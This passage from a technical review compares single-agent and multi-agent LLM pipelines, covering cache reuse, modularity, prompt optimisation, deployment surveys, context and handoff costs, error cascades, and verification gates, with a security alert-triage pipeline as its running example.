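Suppose the three prompts for web-03 had 1,500, 5,000 and 5,500 tokens, and the second and third each began with the full text of the previous prompt. Three separate agents would process 12,000 input tokens. A single conversation would process only the new tokens at each step, which are 1,500, 3,500 and 500, or 5,500 in total. The saving disappears if the agents read entirely different text. It also shrinks if the separate agents can share a cache, which Xu and colleagues assume they can't.

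Reusing the cache works only if the beginning of the text stays the same. Xu and colleagues therefore add each role's instructions at the end of the conversation, as a user message, instead of replacing the standing instructions at the start. This departs slightly from their proposition, and a model might follow the instructions less reliably there.

#### The experiments

Xu and colleagues took workflows designed by two search programs, AFlow and their own OneFlow, and ran each workflow both as separate agents and as one conversation. They used GPT-4o mini on six benchmarks in coding, mathematics and question answering. For OneFlow's workflows, the single conversation matched or slightly beat the separate agents on every benchmark and scored 0.4 points higher on average. For AFlow's workflows, it scored 1.2 points lower on average and 3.7 points lower on HotpotQA, where each question requires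 facts from several documents. Xu and colleagues' summary that the single conversation matches or slightly exceeds the separate agents is therefore a little generous for AFlow.

The total cost over the six benchmarks fell by about 35% for AFlow's workflows and 20% for OneFlow's. These savings are simulated, because Xu and colleagues had no access to GPT-4o mini's cache and calculated what ideal reuse would have cost. They measured real running times with Qwen-3 8B, a model they could run themselves, and found hardly any saving. AFlow's workflow took 53.5 seconds per problem as one conversation and 55.0 as separate agents, while OneFlow's was slower as one conversation, at 4.8 seconds compared with 4.3. Accuracy on HumanEval rose from 86.8% to 90.5% for AFlow's workflow and from 87.0% to 87.4% for OneFlow's.

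Longer tasks may also cause trouble. *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* identifies spreading a task over several turns as the most prominent reason models reason worse in dialogue. The history of a long investigation could also contain thousands of lines of logs. Xu and colleagues suggest summarising earlier turns to shorten the history, but this brings back some of the losses of an ordinary handoff.

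The proposition doesn't cover workflows that mix models, because different models can't share a KV cache. In a pilot test, AFlow's workflows combining GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly did no better than the best single-model workflow. Xu and colleagues say the mixed workflows were not well optimised, and still expect a good combination of cheap and strong models to be useful.

Overall, the experiments suggest that separate contexts add little to accuracy on benchmarks like these when all the agents use the same model. A designer who keeps the agents separate needs another reason, such as modularity or a check that doesn't inherit the earlier agent's assumptions.

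### Modularity, tuning and search

In a modular workflow, a team can inspect, test and tune each stage separately, and replace one without redesigning the rest. In the alert pipeline, an engineer can read the bundle of records passed to validation and see whether a bad summary came from missing evidence or from misjudging the evidence that was there. The team can also save old bundles, change the plugin version in some of them, and run validation alone to check whether it detects the change.

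Most of this is harder in a single conversation. Every later turn includes all the earlier text, so changing the wording of the query prompt also changes the input to validation. A separate validation agent is unaffected as long as the bundle it receives has the same content and format.

Lee and colleagues added a layer to MetaGPT that checks each agent's output and replaces agents that fail or don't respond, while keeping MetaGPT's division of work. This raised MetaGPT's accuracy by an average of 43.7 points. They could add the layer because MetaGPT's agents interact only through messages, which software can intercept before the next agent reads them.

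Modularity also lets software improve prompts automatically. In DSPy, a programming framework, the developer declares each step's inputs and outputs and supplies a way to score the results. An optimiser then tries different instructions and worked examples for the steps and keeps those that score best. GEPA, a more recent method, uses a language model to read the traces of past runs, describe what went wrong and rewrite a step's prompt. It keeps several versions that each do best on some of the examples, so that a prompt with one useful idea isn't discarded because its average score is low. Yue and colleagues class both as ways of tuning a workflow without changing its structure. For the alert pipeline, the score could be how often the suggested action matches experienced analysts' decisions on old alerts.

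AFlow also changes the structure, but before the workflow goes into use. It represents each workflow as code and searches possible designs with Monte Carlo tree search, a method that tries variations on promising candidates and records how they score. OneFlow uses the same approach. It starts with a single model call, tests it on a fifth of the available problems and shows some of the failures to a designer model, which proposes a new workflow. A second model revises the proposal to reduce its cost. The program then tests the result, records whether the change helped and picks another workflow to modify, for 20 rounds.

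On HumanEval, OneFlow's workflow cost $0.026 to run and scored 91.6%, while AFlow's cost $0.198 and scored 90.1%. But when candidates are compared on a fifth of HumanEval, which is only 33 problems, each problem is worth three points and a candidate could easily win by luck. A security team that used 33 old alerts to search for a template would face the same risk, and those alerts might include no real break-ins.

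AFlow remains a reasonably strong baseline. *Meta-Agent* (May 2026) reports that AFlow averaged 80.3 on six benchmarks with GPT-4o mini, compared with 76.0 for asking the model each question several times and taking the most common answer. Meta-Agent, in which a planner model builds a team of agents from a description of the task, scored 82.7. GPT-4o mini is old and fairly weak, so these gaps may not carry over to current models.

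### What companies deploy

Few companies seem to use these optimisers. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, ICML 2026) reports that only 9% of the 53 deployed systems with an answer on this point used one, while 79% relied on prompts that people wrote by hand, sometimes with help from a language model. The study is based on interviews with 20 teams and a survey from April to November 2025. The survey received 306 responses, of which Pan and colleagues analysed the 86 that described systems in production or in a pilot phase.

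Sixteen of the 20 teams used structured workflows, in which developers set the sequence of tasks in advance. Some of these pipelines had more than 20 subtasks. Only one team let its agent explore without such constraints, and it did so in a sandbox isolated from live systems. In the survey, 68% of systems ran at most 10 steps before a human intervened, and 47% ran fewer than five.

The two figures measure different things, although Pan and colleagues treat both as evidence for static workflows. The 68% would include an agent that chooses all its own steps and reports to a human after the eighth, but might exclude a fixed pipeline with 20 subtasks. The interviews are therefore better evidence about fixed structure, though there are only 20 of them.

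One of the interviewed teams automates the preparation of requests for insurance approval, which otherwise takes up clinicians' time. Its workflow always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, and identifies risks, in that order. The agent decides how to complete each subtask but can't change the list. Another model scores the confidence of each answer, and the workflow sends doubtful cases to experts, along with a random sample of the confident ones. This is very similar to alert triage, where software also gathers evidence and a person makes the final decision. In both cases, mistakes may take a long time to discover. The insurance team learns of some errors only when they cause a financial loss or delay a patient's approval.

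The teams gave mostly practical reasons for using fixed workflows. They wanted to control what the system does and give experts a place to review it, and they were willing to give up some capability for reliability. Many had adapted an existing business process. They also limited the number of steps because problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable and long runs took time. Reliability was a widespread concern, and 38% of the 29 survey respondents who ranked their challenges put core technical performance, which includes reliability, first.

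These figures don't show how common fixed workflows are in industry as a whole, and Pan and colleagues warn against reading them as fixed estimates of prevalence. They began with teams in their own professional network and publicised the survey through events at Berkeley, an online course and social media. Most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Survey questions were optional, so the figure for steps comes from 60 systems, not 86. The study also covers only systems that reached deployment, with no comparison group of abandoned projects, so it can't show that fixed workflows succeed more often.

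The data are also more than a year old. The strongest models the teams reported were Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3. Companies may well allow newer models to run longer without review. But regulated businesses will still need an expert's approval however good the model is, so that reason for a fixed workflow should outlast some of the others.

### When a new model breaks an old workflow

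Pan and colleagues found that switching to a newer model can break an existing workflow. This should be the simplest test of modularity, since the new model accepts the same prompt and the code around it stays the same. The workflow can still break because prompts, surrounding code and evaluations "lock onto specific model behaviors". Some teams therefore keep old models running alongside new ones. The study's example is a system that assists with software development from start to finish. The study doesn't report how often upgrades fail.

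This could happen in the alert pipeline. The code goes straight to the summary stage only if the validation agent's output field is exactly "pass". Suppose a new model gives a more careful answer, such as "pass, but the inventory entry is old". This answer is better, but the code treats it as a failure and starts another round of searches, which returns the same entry. After the second failure, the analyst gets a summary with a note that the evidence is incomplete. If this happens with most alerts, analysts will soon ignore the note.

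A strict output format would prevent that failure, but some dependencies between agents are not specified in any format. A new query agent might write broader searches that fill the 100-row limit with routine traffic and push out the one login that mattered. Each search would be valid, and the validation agent could correctly approve every record it received. The old workflow relied on narrow searches, but nobody had written this down. In the similar case of MetaGPT's misplaced files, the Engineer followed the Architect's design, but the tests looked for the files somewhere else.

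Tuning can make these hidden dependencies worse. An optimiser that scores only the final summary will favour validation prompts that compensate for the query agent's particular mistakes. Manual fixes can have the same effect. Pan and colleagues report that 12% of 33 deployed systems had prompts over 10,000 tokens, and their interviews suggest that such prompts grow as teams add safeguards, exceptions and policies. Some of those additions probably correct for one model's tendencies and could be useless or harmful with a different model.

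Splitting a task into stages therefore makes it easier to find and edit a stage, but helps less with predicting what the edit will do. A team can replace the model in the query stage without rewriting the other three, but it should rerun the whole pipeline on old alerts before using it on new ones.

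## Does splitting a task into stages improve results?

Li and Zhu's claim that splitting a task improves performance holds only if three things are true:

1. An agent does a narrow job with little text in front of it better than it does the same job in the middle of a long task.
2. This gain is larger than what the pipeline loses when one stage hands its work to the next.
3. The gain remains when the single agent gets as much computation as the pipeline.

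Researchers have tested all three, but mostly on debates between agents or on teams that a model assembles, so only some of the evidence applies directly to a pipeline like the one for alerts.

### How much a long context hurts

Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, measured the effect of context load in two ways, both with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. In a pilot, they padded 100 arithmetic problems with irrelevant prose and put an instruction at the very top to end the answer with a line in a set format. The model's arithmetic error rate barely changed, from 5.5% with about 100 tokens of context to 6% with 63,000. But the share of answers missing the required last line rose from zero to 25.5%, or 51 answers, 47 of which still had the correct number.

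A human reader would hardly notice the missing line, but in the alert pipeline a missing "pass" would trigger another round of searches. Repeating the instruction next to the question might fix this with less compute than adding a stage, though Anchan and Sen did not try it.

In the main experiment, the model kept a running balance over a long list of transactions, so each step depended on earlier ones. It got 2.7% of steps wrong with under 2,000 tokens of context and 71% wrong with over 36,000. Part of that increase came from percentage fees, which come out wrong whenever the balance is already wrong, and from calls that ran out of output tokens. Excluding those steps, the error rate still rose from 2.1% to 60%.

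How much a short context helps therefore depends heavily on the task, even for the same model. An investigation that keeps referring back to earlier log entries probably resembles the list of transactions more than the padded sums.

### What a handoff can lose

An agent with all the evidence can do anything a later agent could do with a summary of it. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) makes this precise using the data processing inequality, a standard result from information theory.

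Let *Y* be the correct answer, for example whether an alert is a real break-in. Let *C* be everything in the single agent's context, and *M* the message that a later stage would receive. The mutual information *I*(*Y*; *C*) measures how much knowing *C* reduces uncertainty about *Y*. The information that *C* and *M* jointly give about *Y* can be split up in two ways:

*I*(*Y*; *C*, *M*) = *I*(*Y*; *C*) + *I*(*Y*; *M* | *C*) = *I*(*Y*; *M*) + *I*(*Y*; *C* | *M*)

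The earlier stage writes *M* from *C*, so *M* can't tell anyone who already has *C* anything more about *Y*. That makes *I*(*Y*; *M* | *C*) zero. The last term can't be negative, so

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

The same reasoning applies to error rates. If a method predicts *Y* from the message *M* with a 10% error rate, an agent with the full context *C* could match that rate by writing *M* itself and applying the same method. The lowest achievable error with the full context is therefore never higher than with the message, and the two are equal only if the message omits nothing that would improve the prediction.

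If the search in the web-03 case had covered the wrong server, the validation agent could notice this from the records, but not if stage 2 had passed on only the sentence "no unusual logins".

The proof assumes that a model makes the best possible use of *C*, which Tran and Kiela call "perfect context utilization". No real model does this. If a model in effect works from a damaged copy of its context, the inequality doesn't determine whether that copy or a short, accurate message is more informative. The proof also assumes that the later stage gets new information only from the message. A stage that searches a database does get other new information, but a single agent with the same search tool could get it too.

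#### The experiments

Tran and Kiela tested this on questions that require several linked facts, using four models without tools: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro. Every design had the same cap on thinking tokens, the tokens a model writes while reasoning.

Of the five multi-agent designs, the one called Sequential is the most like a staged pipeline. A planner breaks the question into ordered steps, a series of workers solve them and pass their results forward, and an aggregator writes the final answer. The workers share the thinking budget. Average accuracy over the four models and two sets of questions was:

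| Cap on thinking tokens | Single agent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% |

A cap of 100 tokens is too low for useful reasoning in either design, so the first row is of little use for comparing them. The averages also combine models with very different results. At 10,000 tokens, the DeepSeek model scored 41.7% alone and 32.7% in the Sequential design on the harder questions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro did equally well both ways on the easier ones.

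Some of the Sequential design's errors seem to come from losing correct answers between stages. With Gemini 2.5 Flash on the harder questions, only the single agent was right on 124 questions, and only the Sequential design was right on 72. In 23 of those 124, the correct answer appeared in the Sequential design's reasoning but not in its final answer. The single agent made the same kind of error on 9 of the 72. The Sequential design also used about twice as many thinking tokens under the same cap, so a lack of computation doesn't explain its worse results.

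This is good evidence that splitting up a short reasoning problem doesn't help. It is weaker evidence about long investigations, because splitting a short question saves little context. The planner also wrote new steps for every question, whereas the designer of an alert pipeline can choose the stages carefully and test them.

In tests with Qwen3-30B, Tran and Kiela then deliberately damaged the context. When they masked 70% of the tokens or replaced them with random ones, the Sequential design did better, but the single agent did better at 30%. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead throughout. This last test is the closest to a security log, where most lines are genuine but unrelated to the alert.

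### Attention cost and handoff cost

Anchan and Sen reply that Tran and Kiela's result is correct for a model whose accuracy doesn't fall as its context grows. For other models, they argue, whether splitting a task helps depends on how much accuracy an agent loses by carrying a long history and how much is lost when a new agent starts from a summary instead.

They measure both as log-loss, the negative natural logarithm of the chance of success. A step with a 1% chance of failure has a log-loss of about 0.01. If steps fail independently and the task needs all of them to succeed, their log-losses sum to *G*, and the task succeeds with probability e⁻ᴳ.

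Their example is a ledger in which an agent reconciles one transaction per step. The task description takes 1,000 tokens, each step adds 400, and a summary for a new agent takes 300. With *c* tokens of context, a step has a log-loss of

*g*(*c*) = 0.002 + 0.000005*c*

and each handoff costs another 0.02. For a ledger of 50 transactions, this gives:

- **One agent:** the context at step *t* is 1,000 + 400*t* tokens. Adding up *g* over all 50 steps gives 2.90, so the chance of success is 5.5%.
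- **One step per agent:** the first agent has 1,400 tokens of context and a log-loss of 0.009. The other 49 each have 1,700 tokens and a log-loss of 0.0105, plus 0.02 for the handoff. The total is 1.50, and the chance of success is 22.2%.
- **Five steps per agent:** the first agent has a total log-loss of 0.065. The other nine each have 0.0725, plus 0.02 for the handoff. The total is 0.90, and the chance of success is 40.8%.

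The same calculation for other lengths gives:

| Steps | One agent | One step per agent | Five steps per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 83.5% | 75.3% | 85.4% |
| 20 | 57.1% | 55.5% | 71.0% |
| 50 | 5.5% | 22.2% | 40.8% |
| 100 | 0.002% | 4.8% | 16.2% |

The single agent's log-loss grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, because longer tasks have more steps and the later ones are harder. For a chain of fresh agents, it grows only in proportion to the number of steps. With these numbers, a chain of one-step agents starts to outperform the single agent at 22 steps, and a chain of five-step agents does so at 8 steps.

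Handing off after every step is too frequent here. If *h* is the accuracy lost at each handoff and *a* is the accuracy lost to the context that each step adds, the best number of steps per agent on a long task is about √(2*h*/*a*). For the ledger, *h* is 0.02 and *a* is 400 × 0.000005 = 0.002, so the best number is √(0.04/0.002), or about 4.5. If accuracy doesn't fall with context at all, *a* is zero and the single agent does at least as well at any length, which is Tran and Kiela's conclusion.

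Anchan and Sen chose these numbers to be plausible, and real ones could be very different. Still, they suggest that a pipeline with only three model calls has little to gain. Three ledger steps would succeed 96.8% of the time with one agent and 93.2% with three. An alert investigation can add far more than 400 tokens per step, but splitting it up helps only if later agents don't have to read them all. In the web-03 example, the validation and summary prompts had 5,000 and 5,500 tokens. Both agents read nearly all the evidence, so splitting the work hardly shortened their contexts.

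The same model of attention and handoff losses applies to a single agent that clears its history every five steps and continues from its own notes. Codex does something similar when it replaces a long history with a shorter version. The model is therefore an argument for managing context, and a pipeline is only one way to do that.

#### The measured test

The main experiment with gpt-oss-20b tested this on ledgers of 20, 50 and 100 transactions, with 100 ledgers of each length. Some transactions reversed an earlier one and identified it only by its ID, so the model had to find the amount in its history or in a handoff note. In the split version, each agent handled five transactions and then wrote a handoff note with the balance, the open items and the last twelve transactions.

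Anchan and Sen estimated the attention cost from the single-agent runs. For the handoff cost, they used separate ledgers and had the model do the same five transactions twice, once with the full history and once from a note. From these estimates they calculated that splitting should start to win at 10 transactions. The table gives the share of ledgers with every step right, leaving out percentage fees, and with the balance intact at every handoff:

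| Transactions | One agent, predicted | One agent, observed | Five per agent, predicted | Five per agent, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% | 50% | 61% | 69% |
| 50 | 1% | 6% | 27% | 24% |
| 100 | 0% | 0% | 7% | 11% |

The split version also got the final balance right more often, on 64%, 18% and 10% of ledgers, compared with 49%, 4% and 0% for the single agent.

The direction of the result is convincing, but calling the figures "predicted" is a little generous. Only the figures for the split version are a real test, because the single-agent predictions come from the same runs they are compared with. Anchan and Sen also chose their method of analysis after all the runs were complete. Their estimate of the handoff cost is very uncertain, and the break-even point could lie anywhere from 6 to 27 transactions. They tested no ledger shorter than 20 transactions, so the experiment doesn't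 show that a single agent does better on short ones.

The computation wasn't quite equal either. On the shortest ledgers, the split version generated twice as many tokens as the single agent, mostly in notes. On the longest, the two generated about the same number, but the single agent read ten times as much input. Splitting the task improved results on long ledgers, but the split version still got only 10% of them right, which is too few to be useful to an accountant.

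### Whether the gain is only extra computation

A pipeline calls a model several times. A single agent could use the same number of calls to answer the question repeatedly and take the most common answer, a method called self-consistency. If a five-call pipeline is more accurate than a single answer but no more accurate than a vote over five answers, its gain may come from the extra calls rather than the stages.

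In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) re-examined nine published studies covering 516 multi-agent configurations. Under the audit's rules, a multi-agent system gets credit for a gain only if the baseline used at least as much of the resource in question, such as tokens. A gain is ruled out if a baseline did as well while using no more of that resource than the multi-agent system.

The multi-agent system beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but in 53 of those it did not beat a vote. Across all comparisons with votes or budget-matched baselines, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average and tied or lost 74% of the time. The gap was only 1.2 points where the studies had matched a budget, but that figure comes from two studies. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages don't show how often multi-agent systems help in general.

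Much of this evidence is about debate, in which several agents answer the same question and then criticise each other. A staged pipeline gives each agent a different job, so a failure of debate isn't direct evidence against it. The design in the audit closest to a pipeline is Tran and Kiela's Sequential one, which Sajjadi Mohammadabadi classes as a single agent refining its own work. That classification is debatable because the design's workers pass explicit messages. Leaving Sequential out moves the average for Tran and Kiela's study from −0.7 points to +0.2, which implies about −1.6 for Sequential alone, worse than the debates.

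Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also ran new experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. Debate scored 56.7% on a set of general knowledge and reasoning questions, while a vote of 16 answers scored about 58% with fewer tokens. Another test is more relevant to pipelines because it divided the evidence among five agents. Facts that all five could see pointed to a wrong answer, and the facts that favoured the right one were spread among them. After a debate, the agents were right 18.2% of the time, worse than the 25% expected from guessing. One call with all the evidence was right 92.5% of the time and used 777 tokens, compared with 23,604 for the debate. Dividing evidence in a pipeline, for example by giving the logins to one agent and the web requests to another, could therefore go badly wrong with a weak model.

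Automatic design methods often produce workflows that amount to a vote. *The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examined 14 workflows that AFlow had produced for five sets of tasks. Seven of them ran one prompt three times and combined the answers, and four of those seven scored below an ordinary vote over five answers. Across six automatic methods, the extra structure rarely improved on the vote and often cost ten times as much.

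### Which tasks gain from more agents

The largest of these comparisons is *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). It compares a single agent with four kinds of team, in 260 configurations on six benchmarks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, the agents work separately and a program joins their outputs. In centralised teams, an orchestrator hands out work and checks it. In decentralised teams, all the agents talk to each other. Hybrid teams combine an orchestrator with some direct messages between agents. None of the four is a staged pipeline, so the results are only indirect evidence about whether splitting a task into stages helps.

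Teams of agents scored between 80.8% higher and 70.0% lower than a single agent. The largest gain came from a centralised team on financial analysis, where accuracy rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. One agent could study the news about a merger while others read the company's filings or assessed its operations. The largest loss came from independent agents on a planning task in Minecraft, where success fell from 56.8% to 17.0%. All four kinds of team scored at least 39% lower than the single agent on that task. In one example, a single agent looked up a recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the item. A centralised team split the recipe, the inventory and the crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed doing. On average, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents.

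This result casts doubt on the idea that dividing a task generally helps. The large gain came from work that agents could do in parallel, whereas pipeline stages mostly run in sequence. The searches in the alert pipeline can run in parallel, but ordinary code already runs them that way without extra agents.

Kim and colleagues also found that once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks, adding agents tends to make results worse, presumably because there is less left to gain and coordination still adds overhead. This threshold is a rough guide at best. On a benchmark of office tasks, the single agent solved 62.9% and a decentralised team still did slightly better. On command-line tasks, the single agent solved only 34.4% and a centralised team did 19% worse. The formula behind the threshold explains only about 37% of the variation in held-out results. The strongest models in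 the study were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models will be above 45% on many more tasks. If the effect also holds for pipelines, then pipelines have become less useful as models have improved.

The study's "error amplification" figures measure extra work caused by coordination failures, which Kim and colleagues estimated from token records. With a single agent set at 1, the figures are 17.2 for independent agents, 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid ones and 4.4 for centralised ones. This does not mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. The ratio of failed tasks was only about 1.1 to 1.3, and error amplification didn't significantly predict performance once the analysis accounted for the other measures.

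The comparison between teams and single agents also wasn't fully equal. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of iterations, but they estimate that the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens for the same performance. The extra tokens make the teams' losses count more heavily against them and their gains somewhat less impressive.

### A pipeline designed by experts

The best result for a staged pipeline comes from the same study that found so little benefit in automatic designs. Jwalapuram and colleagues wrote 588 problems about share trading. Each one gives a month of prices for several companies and a list of trades by two to six investors, and asks which investor could first, or last, have reached a certain profit. They then built a pipeline for it by hand:

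1. An agent reads the question and lists the investors, the target and the rule for choosing the winner.
2. For each investor, another agent finds the relevant dates and prices.
3. A third agent calculates the profit so far and the price the investor still needs.
4. Python code compares the investors and picks the winner.

Code starts a copy of stages 2 and 3 for each investor, but the workflow is still static.

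GPT-5 solved 48.5% of the problems with a single answer, 57.0% with a vote over five answers, and 96.5% with the pipeline. Using five answers instead of one added only 8.5 points, and the pipeline cost $555 for the whole test compared with $478 for the vote, so extra computation can't explain the pipeline's gain. With GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open model, the pipeline raised accuracy from 26.1% to 36.1% at about a third of the cost. GPT-4o stayed at about 22% because it kept making mistakes in finding and calculating the figures, and a pipeline can't make up for a model that fails at the individual steps.

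It is less clear why the pipeline worked so well. Anchan and Sen see it as a case of reduced attention cost. But Jwalapuram and colleagues give inconsistent figures for the length of the problems, over 50,000 tokens in one place and an average of about 4,300 in another. If the lower figure is right, length probably wasn't the difficulty for GPT-5. The pipeline also came with a correct solution method, worked out by people who had written the problems, and used code for the final comparison. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi lists the result under "unmatched tooling" for similar reasons. The study doesn't test a single agent with the same method and the ability to run Python, which would be a fairer comparison.

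Even so, the designer of a static workflow can supply a known method. The stages of Agentless, a fixed pipeline for repairing software, were also chosen well by people who understood the task. Security teams have playbooks that provide such methods. But if the benefit comes from the written method rather than the division into stages, a single agent might do just as well with the playbook in its prompt.

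### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that divided a task as finely as possible. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, the leading models managed five or six disks but failed almost every time with more.

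Meyerson and colleagues gave each agent a single move. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position of every disk and the previous move, and the agent had to return the next move and the new position. The program sampled responses for each move until one answer led every other by three votes. It discarded responses that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because these were wrong more often. With GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model, the system made every move correctly.

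The arithmetic shows how much the voting contributed. If an agent is right with probability *p* and there is one competing wrong answer, the right answer gets *k* votes ahead first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)

If an agent makes one mistake in a thousand moves, its chance of making a million correct moves in a row is practically zero. If agents vote on each move until one option leads by two votes, the chance rises to about 35%. Requiring a lead of three raises it to about 99.9%.

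Splitting the task makes such voting practical, because whole solutions would almost never match exactly. That doesn't mean each agent should make only one move. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, giving each agent 1,000 moves instead of one would multiply the cost by about 2.7, and giving each 10,000 would multiply it by about 22,000. The formula alone would therefore allow fairly large pieces, but it assumes that agents stay equally accurate as their answers get longer, which they probably wouldn't.

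The puzzle also suits a pipeline unusually well. The positions of the 20 disks fully describe its state, so a handoff loses nothing. Anchan and Sen calculate that the loss at each handoff would have to be around one in a million or less for a task of this length to succeed. The prompt gave the strategy, and every move had one correct answer that code could compare. A short program can solve the whole puzzle, but Meyerson and colleagues chose it to test whether models can carry out a long procedure, which is a reasonable aim.

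Voting works only if the agents' mistakes are mostly independent. In two trial runs on the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times, but in the full run one move needed 18 rounds of votes. Mistakes in alert triage are much less likely to be independent. After the unrecorded plugin rollback, for example, three validation agents would read the same wrong inventory entry and agree that the server is safe.

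## How an early mistake travels and what checks catch

A check between two stages can't catch a mistake that the checker shares, just as a vote can't correct one that all the voters share. In a one-way pipeline, a later stage also usually has only what the earlier stages passed on, and may have no way to check it.

### One false "pass"

Suppose the web-03 alert arrives again, but this time someone at the same outside address logs in to the server at 14:04 with a stolen password. The web log uses local time, but the login log uses UTC, which is an hour behind, so it records the login at 13:04. The query agent overlooks the difference and searches both logs from 13:37 to 14:07.

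The login search is a valid query, so the code runs it, but it returns no rows. The validation agent checks that every record concerns the right server, address and half hour, but an empty result has none to check. It notes "no logins found" and outputs "pass". The summary agent receives the note and the evidence but not the search text. It writes that the logs show no logins between 13:37 and 14:07, and the analyst closes the alert while the attacker is still logged in.

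The claim got stronger along the way, starting as an empty result from one search and ending as a statement about what had happened on the server. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026), which is about medical agents, calls this a cascade, where the next agent treats an erroneous input as correct and builds on it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a real case in which a sequential pipeline settled on a confident probability even though its later stages hadn't checked whether the earlier evidence had any substance.

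The repair takes little work in this example. If the code added the text of each search and the time zone of each log to the bundle, the validation agent could compare them with the alert.

The system often already has the evidence it needs to catch an early mistake. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems to find the first error that led to each failure. Half of these errors came within the first 18% of the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but no response removed the error.

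The sample contains only failures, so these figures don't show that agents rarely correct themselves. Most of the runs came from teams that a model directs or assembles, not from fixed pipelines. A language model did the annotation, and in 37 of 88 runs it placed the origin earlier than the step that human labellers had marked as decisive. The two labels mark slightly different things, but the gap is consistent with Qi and colleagues' warning that cascades obscure their original cause. In the login example, someone reading the trace could easily blame the validation agent.

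### Which structures spread errors

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) tested how much damage one bad agent can do. They gave programming, maths, translation and text-evaluation tasks to six multi-agent systems, two for each of three structures. Without warning the other agents, they made one agent unreliable, either by rewriting its instructions so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages.

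In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later interfered with the messages instead of the agents. In a study of more than 29,000 runs, they deleted messages, delayed them or removed part of their content.

| Structure | Points lost with one faulty agent (Huang and colleagues) | Tasks completed despite message faults (Zhou and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear: each agent passes work to the next | 23.7 | 3.3% |
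| Flat: agents exchange messages as equals | 10.5 | 53.0% |
| Hierarchical: one agent sits above the others | 5.5 | 3.2% |

Both studies found one-way sequences fragile, but they reached opposite conclusions about hierarchies. Whether the deciding agent has a second source of information probably matters more than whether the structure is called a hierarchy. In the hierarchies that Huang and colleagues tested, the top agent saw several answers to the same question and could notice one that differed from the rest. Zhou and colleagues attribute most of the flat teams' advantage to another path for evidence to arrive. Nearly all of that advantage appeared when the fault was in the handoff of evidence to a verifier or decision-maker. For faults in earlier messages, the structures differed by less than 0.7 percentage points.

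A better model didn't make up for the missing path. Switching to a flat structure fixed 19% to 27% of the failed cases, while switching models fixed at most 4.5%. A designer could add a second path to the alert pipeline, without making the team flat, by letting the summary agent read the original search results as well as the validation notes.

The older study's exact figures should be read with some caution. Its systems ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and on three of the four tasks the linear result comes from MetaGPT alone. Its conclusion also gives larger losses for hierarchies (12.1% and 9.2% for the two kinds of fault) without explaining the difference. The ranking is more reliable because it was the same for both models and both kinds of fault.

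An early mistake also seems to do more harm than a later one. MetaGPT solved 22.0% of the programming problems with a faulty Product Manager and 26.8% with a faulty Engineer. The difference is only about eight problems, but it makes sense because every later agent works from the Product Manager's requirements.

Adding connections only partly solves the problem. *ResMAS* (2026) reports that resilience to random agent failures rises with the number of agents and links, but *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* describes designs built around a shared pool as the most vulnerable to cascades. Links help when they carry independent evidence, but more copies of the same claim spread the error.

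### The arithmetic of gates

Suppose a pipeline has five stages, and each does its job correctly 95% of the time. If the stages fail independently and any failure spoils the result, the pipeline succeeds with probability 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Now put a gate after each stage, with one retry if it rejects the work. Let *e* be the chance that the stage fails, *q* the share of failures the gate catches, and *r* the chance that the retry fails too. Anchan and Sen give the remaining failure rate of the stage as

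*e*(1 − *q*) + *eqr*

If a stage fails 5% of the time, its gate catches 80% of failures, and a retry is as good as a first attempt, the failure rate falls to 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.05, or 1.2%. The first term covers failures that the gate misses, and the second covers failures that it catches but the retry doesn't fix. Five such stages all succeed about 94% of the time (0.988⁵).

The checker may have the same blind spots as the worker. For example, it might also mistake UTC for local time. If half of the failures fall in these shared blind spots, the gate catches 40% of all failures instead of 80%. Each stage then fails 3.1% of the time and the pipeline succeeds about 85% of the time, so the gates lose roughly half of their benefit.

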